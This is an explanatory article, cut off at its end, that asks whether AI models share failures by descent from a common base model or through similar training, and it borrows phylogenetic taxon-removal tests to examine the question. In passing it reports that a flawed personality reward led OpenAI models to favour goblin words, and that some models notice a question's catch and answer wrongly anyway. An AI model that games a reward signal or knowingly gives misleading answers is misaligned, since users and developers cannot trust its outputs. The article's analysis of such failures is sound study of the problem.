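# Removing one model at a time to test whether two AI models share failures by common ancestry or by similar post-training

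## What could make two AI models fail in the same way?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chat assistants, often make the same mistakes, even when competing companies built them. Two models may share a fault because both descend from an earlier model that had it, or because each acquired it in separate training. Biologists have a similar problem when two species share a trait. One of their checks is to remove a species from the analysis and see whether the evolutionary tree changes, and researchers could try the same check on AI models. How much they could learn from it depends on what might have caused the shared fault.

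In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got it wrong every time. The wrong answers across the 53 models also relied on much the same reasons, that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Newer models still get questions like this wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, as they stood in July 2026, whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving 46% of the time.

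On its own, the match between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shows very little about why they failed. Wunderlich allowed only two answers, so any two models that got the question wrong had to give the same answer. Their shared reasons are slightly stronger evidence, but the idea that people walk short distances is one of the first anyone would mention.

A long run of matching errors is much stronger evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both get such a question wrong, random picks would match a third of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions they both missed, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Some connection seems almost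 certain, but the figure doesn't show what kind.

### From base model to product

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into one. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of answers and trains the model towards the one that people or other models rated higher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training rewards the ones that score well, often on an automatic check such as whether a sum is correct.

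*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of one such process at the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), then on a smaller mix heavy in mathematics and code, then on long documents. From that base they built Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. They also built RL-Zero, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with no SFT.

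The branches are less separate than this suggests. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Think and Instruct share one round of SFT as well as the base. The Olmo team also included some instruction data and reasoning traces in late base training, so base training and post-training overlap slightly too.

Once a company releases a base model, other people can build on it too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. One IBM model had 146 derivatives over five generations, some of them retrained and others compressed.

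### The rival explanations

An inherited failure is one that two models share because their common base model already had it or was disposed to it. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and its text-only relative Llama 3.1 are a likely example. Kim and colleagues found that the two chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, as one would expect if Meta built the vision model on the text-only one.

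A convergent failure is one that two models develop separately because their training was similar. Clean examples are hard to find, because outsiders rarely know enough about how companies train their models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings may have taught the models the same habits. He also lists overlapping web text and similar architecture as possible causes, and his data cannot separate these explanations.

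How a single training run can create a fault is better documented. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the odd fondness of OpenAI's models for goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. If another company had rewarded playfulness in the same careless way, its models might have picked up a similar habit without any contact between the two companies.

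The goblins also illustrate a borrowed failure, which a model acquires by training on another model's outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which answers containing the creatures went back into training as SFT examples. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its SFT data found many examples containing them. Both models come from the same company, so descent may also have contributed.

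Two models may also fail in the same way because they learned from the same bad text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in at least 22 scientific papers, apparently created by a digitising error and again, decades later, by a mistranslation from Farsi. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently reproduced it when given snippets of the original text, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages. Both companies had access to the same text, so neither a common base model nor similar post-training is needed to explain the shared error. A shared architecture could also cause shared failures by making some mistakes more likely in every model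 of that design.

The simplest explanation is that some questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer. When Wunderlich's team asked 10,000 people the car-wash question, only 71.5% chose the correct answer, driving. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Difficulty alone can make two unrelated models fail on the same questions. Suppose there are 100 failure items (a failure item is one test question on which each model either fails or does not), 80 easy and 20 hard. Two models with no shared history each fail 5% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, independently of each other. Each model then fails 16 items on average. If those failures fell at random across the 100 items, the models would share about 2.6 of them. Because the failures are concentrated in the hard items,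 the models share about 7.4, nearly all of them hard.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of joint failure into two parts:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' failure rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is any overlap beyond that. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.36, which happens to equal one of the figures Gorbett and colleagues obtained for real models from the same family. So a correlation of that size doesn't prove that two models are related, at least without accounting for difficulty.

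### Descent and convergence in biology

Biologists classify shared traits in a similar way. Closely related species share most of their traits because a common ancestor had them. In *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, Allard and Kumar define convergent evolution as the independent acquisition of similar traits in several species. For example, birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately.

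Convergence can mislead people who build evolutionary trees. Early trees built from a single protein put the harbour seal with whales and dolphins, and a leaf-eating monkey with cattle and their relatives, because the proteins had changed in similar ways under similar demands. Allard and Kumar also stress how much similarity arises by chance. One search for genes behind echolocation reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome, but later work found similar levels of signal when it grouped echolocating bats with cows. A count of failures shared by two AI models likewise needs to be compared with counts from pairs of models that have no particular reason to match.

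Closely related models can also converge, with each developing the same fault after leaving a base that lacked it. Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the descriptive data attached to models on Hugging Face, such as licence, language and task. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, so they must often have changed in the same direction. These data don't measure behaviour, but they show that models with the same parent can share traits they did not inherit from it.

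### What turns on the answer

Where a developer should fix a shared failure depends on its cause. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base training and about 9 of post-training. Redoing the base is therefore slow, and every product built on the old one would need post-training again. The developer can instead try to train a fault inherited from the base out of each product, but the next product may still have it. A fault in the post-training recipe is easier to remove at the source. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company resorted to adding an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to reduce mentions of goblins.

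Knowing the cause also helps predict which other models will have the fault. If it comes from IBM's base model, any of the 146 derivatives may have it, including those nobody has tested. If it came from a post-training recipe, it may appear in a model on an unrelated base that went through the same recipe, but a new model on IBM's base with a different recipe may well not have it. If the fault was learned from another model's outputs, it should appear wherever developers have trained on those outputs.

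Two models that fail in the same way may count as only one piece of evidence if they inherited the failure from the same base model. Suppose someone suspects that preference training causes a certain fault because ten assistants have it. If all ten descend from one base model that already had the fault, they count as a single case, and preference training may have had nothing to do with it. If they come from ten separate base models that didn't have the fault until preference training, the suspicion looks much stronger.

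People who use several models to check one another face a related problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated their worth in independent votes with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Two judges with that correlation would be worth about 1.4. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, against a theoretical 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall, though that measure would miss questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

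The reason for the correlation matters when choosing a replacement judge, though it makes no difference to the vote. A model built on a different base should help if the shared errors are inherited, but will probably help little if they come from web text that every developer uses.

### Relationship and origin

How two models are related is a separate question from where a particular failure came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the relationship using a tree with a base model at the root. Every other model has exactly one parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, and models with the same parent are siblings. Any two models in the tree have only one relationship, but they may share hundreds of failures, each with its own history.

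Knowing that two animals are related does not show which of their shared traits they inherited from a common ancestor. Bats and dolphins both feed their young on milk because a common ancestor did, but their lineages evolved echolocation separately.

Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct certainly share a base model, but a failure in both could come from that base, from the supervised fine-tuning they share, or from separate rounds of reinforcement learning that happened to reward the same behavior. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias in its answers after fine-tuning. An inherited failure may therefore not be visible in the base model, and a researcher who tested only that model could mistake the failure for a new one.

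It is unclear how text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are related. If one is a renamed copy of the other, that would explain why they share about 3,100 errors, but not where each error came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are very unlikely to share a base model, because Anthropic and OpenAI pretrain their own, but the source of their car-wash mistake is also unknown. Ignorance is probably not the full explanation. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models often notice the catch in questions like this and carry on with the task anyway. Both models could have picked up that habit from similar post-training or from the same web text. More than a quarter of people also get the question wrong.

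## How does removing one species at a time test an evolutionary tree?

To tell whether two species inherited a shared trait or evolved it separately, biologists need to know how the species are related. They usually have to infer the evolutionary tree from traits too, so traits that evolved separately can distort the tree in a way that makes them look inherited. Removing one species and rebuilding the tree shows how much of its structure depended on that species.

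### Building a tree from traits

A biologist starts with a table of the traits each taxon has. A taxon (plural taxa) is one unit at the tip of the tree, usually a species. The simplest way to build a tree from the table is parsimony, which means choosing the tree that needs the fewest trait changes to explain the data.

There are only three possible trees for a cow, a dolphin, a flying fox (a fruit bat that doesn't echolocate) and a horseshoe bat (which does), if we ignore where the root goes. The cow has to pair with one of the other three animals, and the remaining two pair with each other. The table gives the smallest number of times each trait must have appeared or disappeared on each tree.

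| Trait | Animals that have it | Cow paired with dolphin | Cow paired with flying fox | Cow paired with horseshoe bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | both bats | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stomach with several chambers | cow, dolphin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Echolocation | dolphin, horseshoe bat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Milk | all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The tree that pairs the cow with the dolphin, and the two bats with each other, needs only four changes. Echolocation has to change twice on that tree, which suggests that the dolphin and the horseshoe bat didn't inherit it from a common ancestor. Milk, which all four animals produce, doesn't help choose between trees. A trait found in only one of the animals wouldn't help either, because it would need one change on every tree. With four species, only a trait that two have and two lack can favour one tree over another.

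### When parsimony gives the wrong tree

Parsimony places the bats correctly because two traits support the true tree and only one supports a different tree. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, worked out when misleading traits will outnumber accurate ones.

He imagined four species in which A is most closely related to B, and C to D. A and C have changed far more than B and D, perhaps because they evolved faster. Each trait has two states and switches between them with probability $p$ on each of the branches leading to A and C. It switches with a smaller probability $q$ on each of the branches leading to B and D, and on the middle branch that connects the two pairs. Biologists draw branches with more change as longer, so A and C are on long branches.

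A switch on the middle branch leaves A and B in one state and C and D in the other, which supports the true tree. But if a trait happens to switch on both long branches, A and C match each other and differ from B and D. Parsimony treats that match as evidence that A and C are related. This is long-branch attraction, the false grouping of two much-changed taxa because they happen to share separately acquired traits. Felsenstein showed that, provided $q$ is below one half, parsimony will settle on the false pair as the number of traits grows whenever

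$$p^2 > q(1-q)$$

The left side is the probability of a switch on both long branches. When $q$ is small, the right side is close to $q$, the probability of a switch on the middle branch. So, roughly, parsimony fails when two coincidental changes are more likely than one informative change.

If $q$ is 0.05, the right side is 0.0475 and the threshold for $p$ is its square root, about 0.22. For 1,000 traits, Felsenstein's model gives the following average numbers supporting each pairing when $p$ is just below the threshold and when it is well above it.

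| $p$ | A with B (true) | A with C | A with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 43 | 37 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 41 | 79 | 23 |

The other traits, more than 850 in each case, fit all three trees equally well. Raising $p$ from 0.20 to 0.30 hardly affects the support for the true tree but more than doubles the support for pairing A with C.

Collecting more traits of the same kind makes the incorrect A–C pairing more likely to win. With $p$ at 0.30, the true pairing would beat it by luck about one time in ten with 100 traits, but less than one time in a thousand with 1,000. Nylander (2001), in *Taxon Sampling in Phylogenetic Analysis*, quotes Swofford and colleagues' advice that the only hope in this situation is to sample few enough traits to get lucky.

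Felsenstein's very simple model assumes that traits change independently and that the same probabilities apply to all of them, and he said that real data would hardly ever meet those conditions. For years biologists doubted that long-branch attraction affected real trees. Bergsten (2005), in *A review of long-branch attraction*, argues that by then there were too many plausible examples to dismiss. He also describes a simulation by Huelsenbeck and Lander, who generated trees at random to see how often parsimony would produce the wrong one. It rarely did when the analysis included every species, but it did 13% of the time in the worst case, where the eight species analysed were only 1% of the group.

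Leaving out relatives matters because it makes branches longer. A species that splits off partway along a long branch divides it in two, which helps show where each change happened. Bergsten therefore recommends adding species where possible, though the ones that would help are sometimes extinct.

Another remedy is to replace parsimony with maximum likelihood, which finds the tree and the probabilities of change that together make the observed data most likely. It can allow for some matches between long branches being coincidental. With enough data it reaches the true tree, but only if its assumptions about how traits change are right. Felsenstein described this advantage in the same paper, but he thought biologists would hardly ever have a model of trait change that they could believe. According to Bergsten, maximum likelihood is less prone to long-branch attraction than parsimony but not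 immune. Critics say it can also make the opposite mistake, separating two long branches that belong together.

### Removing each species in turn

A taxon jackknife removes each taxon in turn and rebuilds the tree to see which parts depend on that taxon. Mariadassou, Bar-Hen and Kishino (2012), in *Taxon Influence Index*, trace the idea to a procedure Lanyon proposed in 1985. He started with a table of distances, which gives one number for how different each pair of taxa is. From a table of $n$ taxa he made $n$ smaller tables, each lacking a different taxon, and built a tree from each. He then combined the $n$ trees into a consensus tree containing the groupings on which they agreed. Comparing the consensus with the tree built from all the taxa shows which parts of the full tree depend on the choice of taxa.

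In 1995 Siddall adapted the procedure to parsimony. He kept the full tree and gave each group in it a score, the jackknife monophyly index, based on how many of the $n$ rebuilt trees still contained that group. (A monophyletic group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants.) With 20 taxa, a group that remains after 18 of the 20 removals scores 90%.

Both procedures find the weak parts of a tree, but they don't identify the taxa responsible. Mariadassou and colleagues designed the taxon influence index (TII) to do that. For taxon $i$ it is

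$$\mathrm{TII}(i) = d(T_i, T^*_i)$$

Calculating the index takes two trees. To get $T^*_i$, the researcher builds a tree from all the taxa and then removes taxon $i$, leaving the rest of the tree in place. To get $T_i$, the researcher deletes taxon $i$ from the data and builds a new tree from what remains. Both trees contain the same taxa, and $d$ is the distance between them. If taxon $i$ had no effect on how the others were arranged, the trees are identical and the index is zero.

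The usual choice for $d$ is the Robinson-Foulds distance. Every internal branch of a tree divides the taxa into two sets, one on each side. The distance is the number of divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. Mariadassou and colleagues illustrate it with six taxa, A to F. After C is removed, each five-taxon tree has two internal branches. The trees share one division, and each has one that the other lacks, so the distance is 2.

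They applied the index to 68 mammals, using 3,658 positions in proteins encoded by mitochondrial DNA. The index works with any method that produces a single tree, and they used maximum likelihood. The guinea pig, which earlier researchers had struggled to place, had the highest score, 12. Removing it therefore changed 6 of the 64 internal branches in the tree of the remaining 67 species. Some of the changes were far from the guinea pig. The groupings among the insectivores broke up, and the northern tree shrew, six branches away, changed position.

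Two other species, the European red squirrel and the rabbit, reached the cutoff of 8, which was two standard deviations above the mean. Removing any one of 20 species did not change the tree's shape. The number of influential species depended heavily on the assumptions about how proteins change, and rose to between 10 and 12 under some alternatives, but the guinea pig was the most influential under every set of assumptions.

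Most of the other species scored 4. Removing any one of 37 of them changed only the same two small groups, one joining the aardvark to the tenrec and the other joining the elephant shrew to the golden mole. Those groups had so little support that removing almost any species could rearrange them. Only 11 species affected any other part of the tree. So when removing a species changes a tree, the cause may be a weakly supported branch elsewhere and have little to do with the species removed.

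Those 11 species had branches 81% longer than average, as expected if long-branch attraction were involved. But only 8 of the 17 species with the longest branches were among the 11. In a second dataset, which had 28 taxa, mostly reptiles, the influential taxa had branches of ordinary length. A high score therefore can't be taken as a sign of long-branch attraction.

A high score also doesn't show that a species is harming the tree. When Mariadassou and colleagues removed the guinea pig, support for the rest of the tree generally fell, so the guinea pig may have been helping. A low score can also mislead. If the data contain two copies of the same species, removing either one has no effect because the other remains. Half of the species that had no effect belonged to a pair of close relatives, and the paper suggests that removing both members of such a pair together might be worthwhile.

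The result also depends on how the distance between trees is measured. When a single species moves across a tree, it can alter every division along its path, so the Robinson-Foulds distance may make one long move look like several changes. The documentation for *TaxonInfluence*, a software function that calculates the index under parsimony, describes this distance as unsuitable, and the function uses another by default. Parsimony also often produces several equally good trees, so the function reports the largest and smallest distances between them.

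### Removing one member of a suspect pair

When biologists already suspect that two particular taxa are grouped together by mistake, they can use a more targeted check, removing one at a time, because two long branches cannot attract each other if only one is present. Siddall and Whiting (1999), in *Long-branch abstractions*, used this check to defend two disputed groupings, one of insects and one of parasites, and Pol and Siddall returned to it in 2001.

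The researcher rebuilds the tree twice, each time leaving out a different member of the pair. If the two were grouped together only because of long-branch attraction, at least one of them should move to a different part of the tree when its partner is missing. If neither moves, long-branch attraction between them can't explain their position. Biologists call this long-branch extraction, or the extraction test for short.

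Felsenstein's example is too small for the test, because removing one of its four species leaves three, which can be joined in only one way. We can add a fifth species, E, that splits off from the middle of his tree, with A and B still at one end and C and D at the other. The branches to A and C still have a $p$ of 0.30, and every other branch, including the one to E and the two middle branches, has a $q$ of 0.05.

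With all five species present, parsimony wrongly pairs A with C because that tree needs about 24 fewer changes per 1,000 traits than the true one. Placing the false pair next to B takes as many changes on average as placing it next to D, so the placement is random. Suppose the pair ends up next to B.

When C is removed, A stays next to B, its true relative. About 44 traits in 1,000 support that position, and 27 support the best alternative. When C is put back and A is removed instead, C leaves B and joins D, its true relative, again by 44 traits to 27. Only the removal of A exposes the false pair, because the pair happened to be next to B already, so a researcher who removed only C would have noticed nothing wrong.

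Bergsten recommends the test whenever there is reason to suspect long-branch attraction. It removes the supposed cause and keeps nearly all the other data, while some rival checks discard much more, such as a third of the positions in a gene. But he cautions that the test examines the relationship between the two taxa only indirectly, since they are never in the same analysis, and that only an analysis of all the taxa and traits together can be relied on to find the most parsimonious tree.

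His other reservation is about pairs that pass, meaning that each taxon goes to the same place in the tree when the other is absent. The two taxa could be each other's closest relatives, or they could have split off from the same lineage one after the other, with a short stretch of shared history in between. The test can't distinguish these possibilities.

Other long branches can also interfere with the test. Biologists often include an outgroup, a more distant relative that shows where the root of the tree belongs. Bergsten points out that an outgroup is nearly always on a long branch, because researchers seldom include many of its relatives. It may therefore attract whichever suspect species remains. He advises building every tree both with and without the outgroup.

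Removing a taxon can also lengthen a branch, which might cause a new error. In the five-species example, removing C merges two short branches into a longer one leading to D. The probability that a trait differs between the two ends of the branch rises from 0.05 to 0.095. D still ends up in the right place, but the longer branch might cause a mistake in a less favourable tree. Because of this and the weak branches in the mammal tree, a move is hard to interpret by itself. It would be more informative if the suspect moved only when the researcher removed its partner, and not when the researcher removed other taxa.

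Bergsten also describes a test based on simulation. The researcher assumes a tree in which the suspect species are far apart, generates artificial data from it using realistic branch lengths, and sees whether parsimony still groups them together. If it does, the branches are long enough to attract each other. The species might still be true relatives, since a fast rate of change can be inherited.

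### Why removal does not measure error

The taxon jackknife is a sensitivity check, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data used. If a group is still there after 95% of removals, that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the group is real.

Biologists usually estimate the error due to having a limited number of traits with the bootstrap, which Felsenstein (1985) introduced to the field in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*. It keeps every species and resamples the traits. A computer draws 100 traits at random from a table of 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It builds a tree from the new table and repeats the process many times. The support for a group is the percentage of these trees that contain it.

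Felsenstein tried this on ten kinds of fossil horse. Ten different trees tied for the fewest changes, and all ten contained the same four groups. But only one of those groups came close to his 95% standard, appearing in 47 of 50 bootstrap samples. The other three appeared in only about two-thirds of the samples.

The bootstrap treats each trait as a separate draw from the same source. Every trait evolved on the same tree, so if the traits also evolved independently, the variation between resamples shows roughly how much the result would vary with a new set of traits. But real traits are often correlated. Felsenstein warned that 50 traits might carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, in which case the bootstrap would make the tree look more certain than it is.

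The assumption of independence is wrong for taxa because they are related, and the tree is meant to show how. In another paper from 1985, *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein called species from a branching tree "manifestly nonindependent". Eight species that form four pairs of very close relatives provide little more information than four species would. Biologists also choose which species to study, often because they are easy to obtain or represent a major group, so the species aren't a random sample.

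A group's jackknife score depends partly on which other species are in the table. Suppose a group disappears from the tree only when one particular species is removed. Adding a near-copy of that species would keep the group in the tree after every removal, although the copy provides almost no new evidence.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the mammal data. Mariadassou and colleagues calculated a score much like Siddall's for each branch and compared it with the bootstrap. Apart from the two very weak groups, the branches that scored below 100% on both measures had bootstrap support of 75% or less, but each survived more than 92% of the removals. Removing one species out of 68 disturbs the data much less than redrawing all the traits, so a high survival rate is easy to achieve.

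The bootstrap can't correct a method that is biased towards the wrong tree. In Felsenstein's four-species case, with $p$ at 0.30 and 1,000 traits, nearly every resample would pair A with C, because each contains the same surplus of coincidental matches. The false pair would therefore have bootstrap support close to 100%. The extraction test would expose this error in the five-species version.

Biologists disagree about how much weight to give such a result. Grant and Kluge (2003), in *Data exploration in phylogenetic inference*, accept that if neither taxon moves when the other is removed, attraction between them did not produce the grouping. But they deny that the procedure tests how the taxa are related, because it adds no new evidence. They would keep the tree that best explains all the data whether or not either taxon moved. Bergsten regards the procedure as a strong test, in effect an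 experiment that removes the suspected cause.

Bergsten is right that the long-branch explanation makes a prediction that removing a species can contradict. But Grant and Kluge have a point that when a species does move, a weakly supported branch could be the cause, and that a smaller dataset is not automatically a better guide than the full one. They still consider the test useful for deciding what to study next. A biologist could look for species that divide the long branches, or turn to anatomical traits, which are less likely than DNA to match by coincidence.

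## How has the removal test fared on real organisms?

In 1999, Siddall and Whiting used the extraction test to defend two groupings, one that joined parasitic insects to flies and another that joined two kinds of aquatic parasite. Biologists have since sequenced far more DNA from these organisms and found that the first grouping was wrong and the second was right.

Critics had blamed both groupings on long-branch attraction. Siddall and Whiting answered that long branches "cannot attract each other in their mutual absence", and concluded that attraction hadn't produced either grouping. They added that attraction couldn't explain anatomical similarities, such as the balancing organs that the insects share with flies. They also suspected that maximum likelihood wrongly separates long branches.

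### Strepsiptera and flies

Strepsiptera are small insects that grow up inside other insects. In one of their two main groups, the adult female stays in her host and has no distinct head, legs or wings. Such bodies are hard to compare with those of other insects, and the DNA of Strepsiptera has changed unusually fast. Biologists have at various times placed them with wasps, with flies, beside the beetles and among the beetles.

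The case against the fly grouping was still fairly weak in 1999. Huelsenbeck had shown by simulation that the two branches were long enough to attract each other, and maximum likelihood put Strepsiptera with beetles. But Bergsten, who regards long-branch attraction as a widespread problem, later called the evidence of that time inadequate. The analyses left out important anatomical data and covered very few species, and the result depended on a single character in the DNA alignment.

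*Strepsiptera, Phylogenomics and the Long Branch Attraction Problem* (Boussau, Walton and colleagues, 2014) provides much better evidence. The team compared 36 insect species at 92,836 positions in their proteins. An earlier genome study had put Strepsiptera beside beetles, but it included only two beetles and no lacewings, which are close relatives of beetles. Boussau's team added a lacewing and several beetles, including members of the two families that some biologists had proposed as the nearest relatives of Strepsiptera. They built trees with three statistical models of how proteins change. All three put Strepsiptera beside the beetles as a whole, with lacewings as the next closest relatives.

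Parsimony never produced this arrangement. Its best tree needed 362,884 changes and put Strepsiptera just outside a group made up of beetles and lacewings. Placing Strepsiptera next to the beetles would have required only 81 more changes, but none of the 1,026 trees from 1,000 bootstrap samples had them beside or among the beetles. The old association with flies remained, but was weaker. Strepsiptera were next to flies in 197 of the trees, and next to a group containing flies, butterflies and moths in 343, though these counts may overlap.

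The models could have been wrong too, so Boussau and colleagues checked whether each could reproduce the average number of different amino acids at a position across the 36 species. In the real proteins, it was 3.33. The simplest model predicted 3.90, which is too much variety, so it would tend to underestimate how often two species match by coincidence. Another model predicted only 2.70 and probably overestimated these coincidences. Both put Strepsiptera beside beetles, so neither error is likely to explain the result.

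The grouping that the test had cleared was therefore false. The balancing organs must have evolved separately, which fits their anatomy, since they are modified hindwings in flies and modified forewings in Strepsiptera. It is less certain that long-branch attraction caused the error. Boussau and colleagues thought it a possible cause, but said that other features of the data, such as differences in amino-acid composition between species, could also mislead parsimony. If one of those was responsible, Siddall and Whiting were right that the two branches had not attracted each other, but wrong to group flies with Strepsiptera.

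### Myxozoa and Polypodium

Myxozoa are microscopic parasites, one of which causes whirling disease in trout and salmon. *Polypodium* spends most of its life inside the eggs of sturgeon and paddlefish. Both have stinging capsules like those of cnidarians, the group that includes corals and jellyfish. But early evolutionary trees based on a single gene, 18S, grouped the two parasites together, next to the bilaterians, the group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates.

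In *Phylogenetic placement of the enigmatic parasite, Polypodium hydriforme, within the Phylum Cnidaria*, Evans, Lindner and colleagues (2008) added part of a second gene, 28S, and many more cnidarians. They then removed the groups with long branches and rebuilt the tree. Their maximum likelihood results follow.

| Genes | Removed | Position of *Polypodium* | Position of Myxozoa |
|---|---|---|---|
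| 18S | nothing | with Myxozoa, next to bilaterians | with *Polypodium*, next to bilaterians |
| 18S | Myxozoa | among cnidarians | – |
| 18S and 28S | nothing | among cnidarians | next to bilaterians |
| 18S and 28S | Myxozoa | among cnidarians | – |
| 18S and 28S | *Polypodium* | – | next to bilaterians |
| 18S and 28S | bilaterians | among cnidarians, with Myxozoa | among cnidarians, with *Polypodium* |
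| 18S and 28S | *Polypodium* and bilaterians | – | outside the cnidarians |

In trees built from 18S alone, *Polypodium* moved from the bilaterians to the cnidarians when the Myxozoa were removed. This is the kind of move the extraction test is meant to detect, and Evans and colleagues concluded that *Polypodium* was a cnidarian and did not group with Myxozoa. They were less sure where the Myxozoa belonged. In the trees from both genes, Myxozoa joined *Polypodium* when the bilaterians were absent and joined the bilaterians when *Polypodium* was absent, so they seemed only to move to the next-longest branch when a long branch was removed.

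Read as an extraction test, these results count against pairing *Polypodium* with Myxozoa, but later work supports the pair. In *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*, Nesnidal, Helmkampf and colleagues (2013) used 128 genes from 57 taxa and found that Myxozoa were cnidarians. Their data rejected a grouping with bilaterians (p = 0.002), but they had no comparable data for *Polypodium*, so they could not test the pair. In *Genomic insights into the evolutionary origin of Myxozoa within Cnidaria*, Chang, Neuhof and colleagues (2015) used genome-scale data from *Polypodium* and a broad range of Myxozoa, and found that the two were both cnidarians and each other's closest relatives. Paulyn Cartwright co-wrote both this paper and the 2008 paper that had separated the two.

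In *Quantitative Insights into the Contribution of Nematocysts to the Adaptive Success of Cnidarians*, Guo, Whipps and colleagues (2022) recovered the same pair from 146 genes and 105 taxa. They deleted the fastest-changing positions in steps, which should weaken any false attraction. The main groupings remained until they had deleted well over half the data.

If *Polypodium* really was related to Myxozoa, it probably moved in 2008 because the pair had been in the wrong place on the tree. The Myxozoa may have been attracted to the bilaterians and pulled *Polypodium* along. With the Myxozoa removed, *Polypodium* could return to the cnidarians, where both belong. A move suggests that something was wrong with the original position, but the mistake may involve a third group rather than the suspect pair.

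### The next longest branch

Bergsten's own analysis of mammals has the same problem, although the test began well. He used parsimony to build a tree from 16,397 DNA positions in 44 species, including two marsupials as the outgroup. The tree separated the tenrec, a small mammal from Madagascar, from all the other placental mammals. When he removed the marsupials, the tenrec grouped with the golden mole, a relationship that other evidence also supports. So the marsupials had apparently caused the tenrec to be misplaced.

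Then Bergsten put the marsupials back and removed the tenrec. The marsupials now attached to the mouse and rat, separating them from the other rodents. When he removed the mouse and rat as well, the marsupials attached to the elephant shrews, which also have long branches. When he removed the elephant shrews too, parsimony finally put the root where his model-based analysis had, between a group of African mammals and all the rest. Even then, that root appeared in only 24% of resampled datasets, while a different root appeared in 30%. Bergsten concluded that removing species was useful for exploring a problem but not for finding a better tree.

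A third long branch can also hide a false pair completely. In the five-species example from the previous section, A and C are on long branches but belong with B and D respectively. Suppose we lengthen E's branch too, raising its probability of a switch from 0.05 to 0.25, and change nothing else.

With enough traits, parsimony will pair A with C and B with D, and put E in between. If we remove C, on average 65 traits in 1,000 support pairing A with E and only 47 support pairing it with B, so A stays next to E. If we remove A instead, C stays next to E by the same margin. The false pair passes the test because neither species moves.

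This undermines the argument from mutual absence. C can't attract A once it is removed, but E can still keep A in the same wrong place. We can't tell from the later Strepsiptera trees whether this happened in 1999, but it is one way the test could have let a false grouping pass.

### Testing extraction on simulated data

With real organisms, biologists have to judge the test against other inferred trees. O'Connor, Sundberg and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of long branch extraction and long branch shortening*, avoided this by simulating DNA on two six-species trees they had chosen. In each tree, two species were on branches whose length could differ from the rest. Those two species were close relatives in one tree but not in the other, where parsimony might join them by mistake.

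The team tried 20 lengths for the two suspect branches and 20 for the others. For each of the 400 combinations, they generated 100 datasets of 2,000 DNA positions, which made 40,000 datasets for each tree. They then checked whether an automated extraction test would detect long-branch attraction where it was known to affect parsimony.

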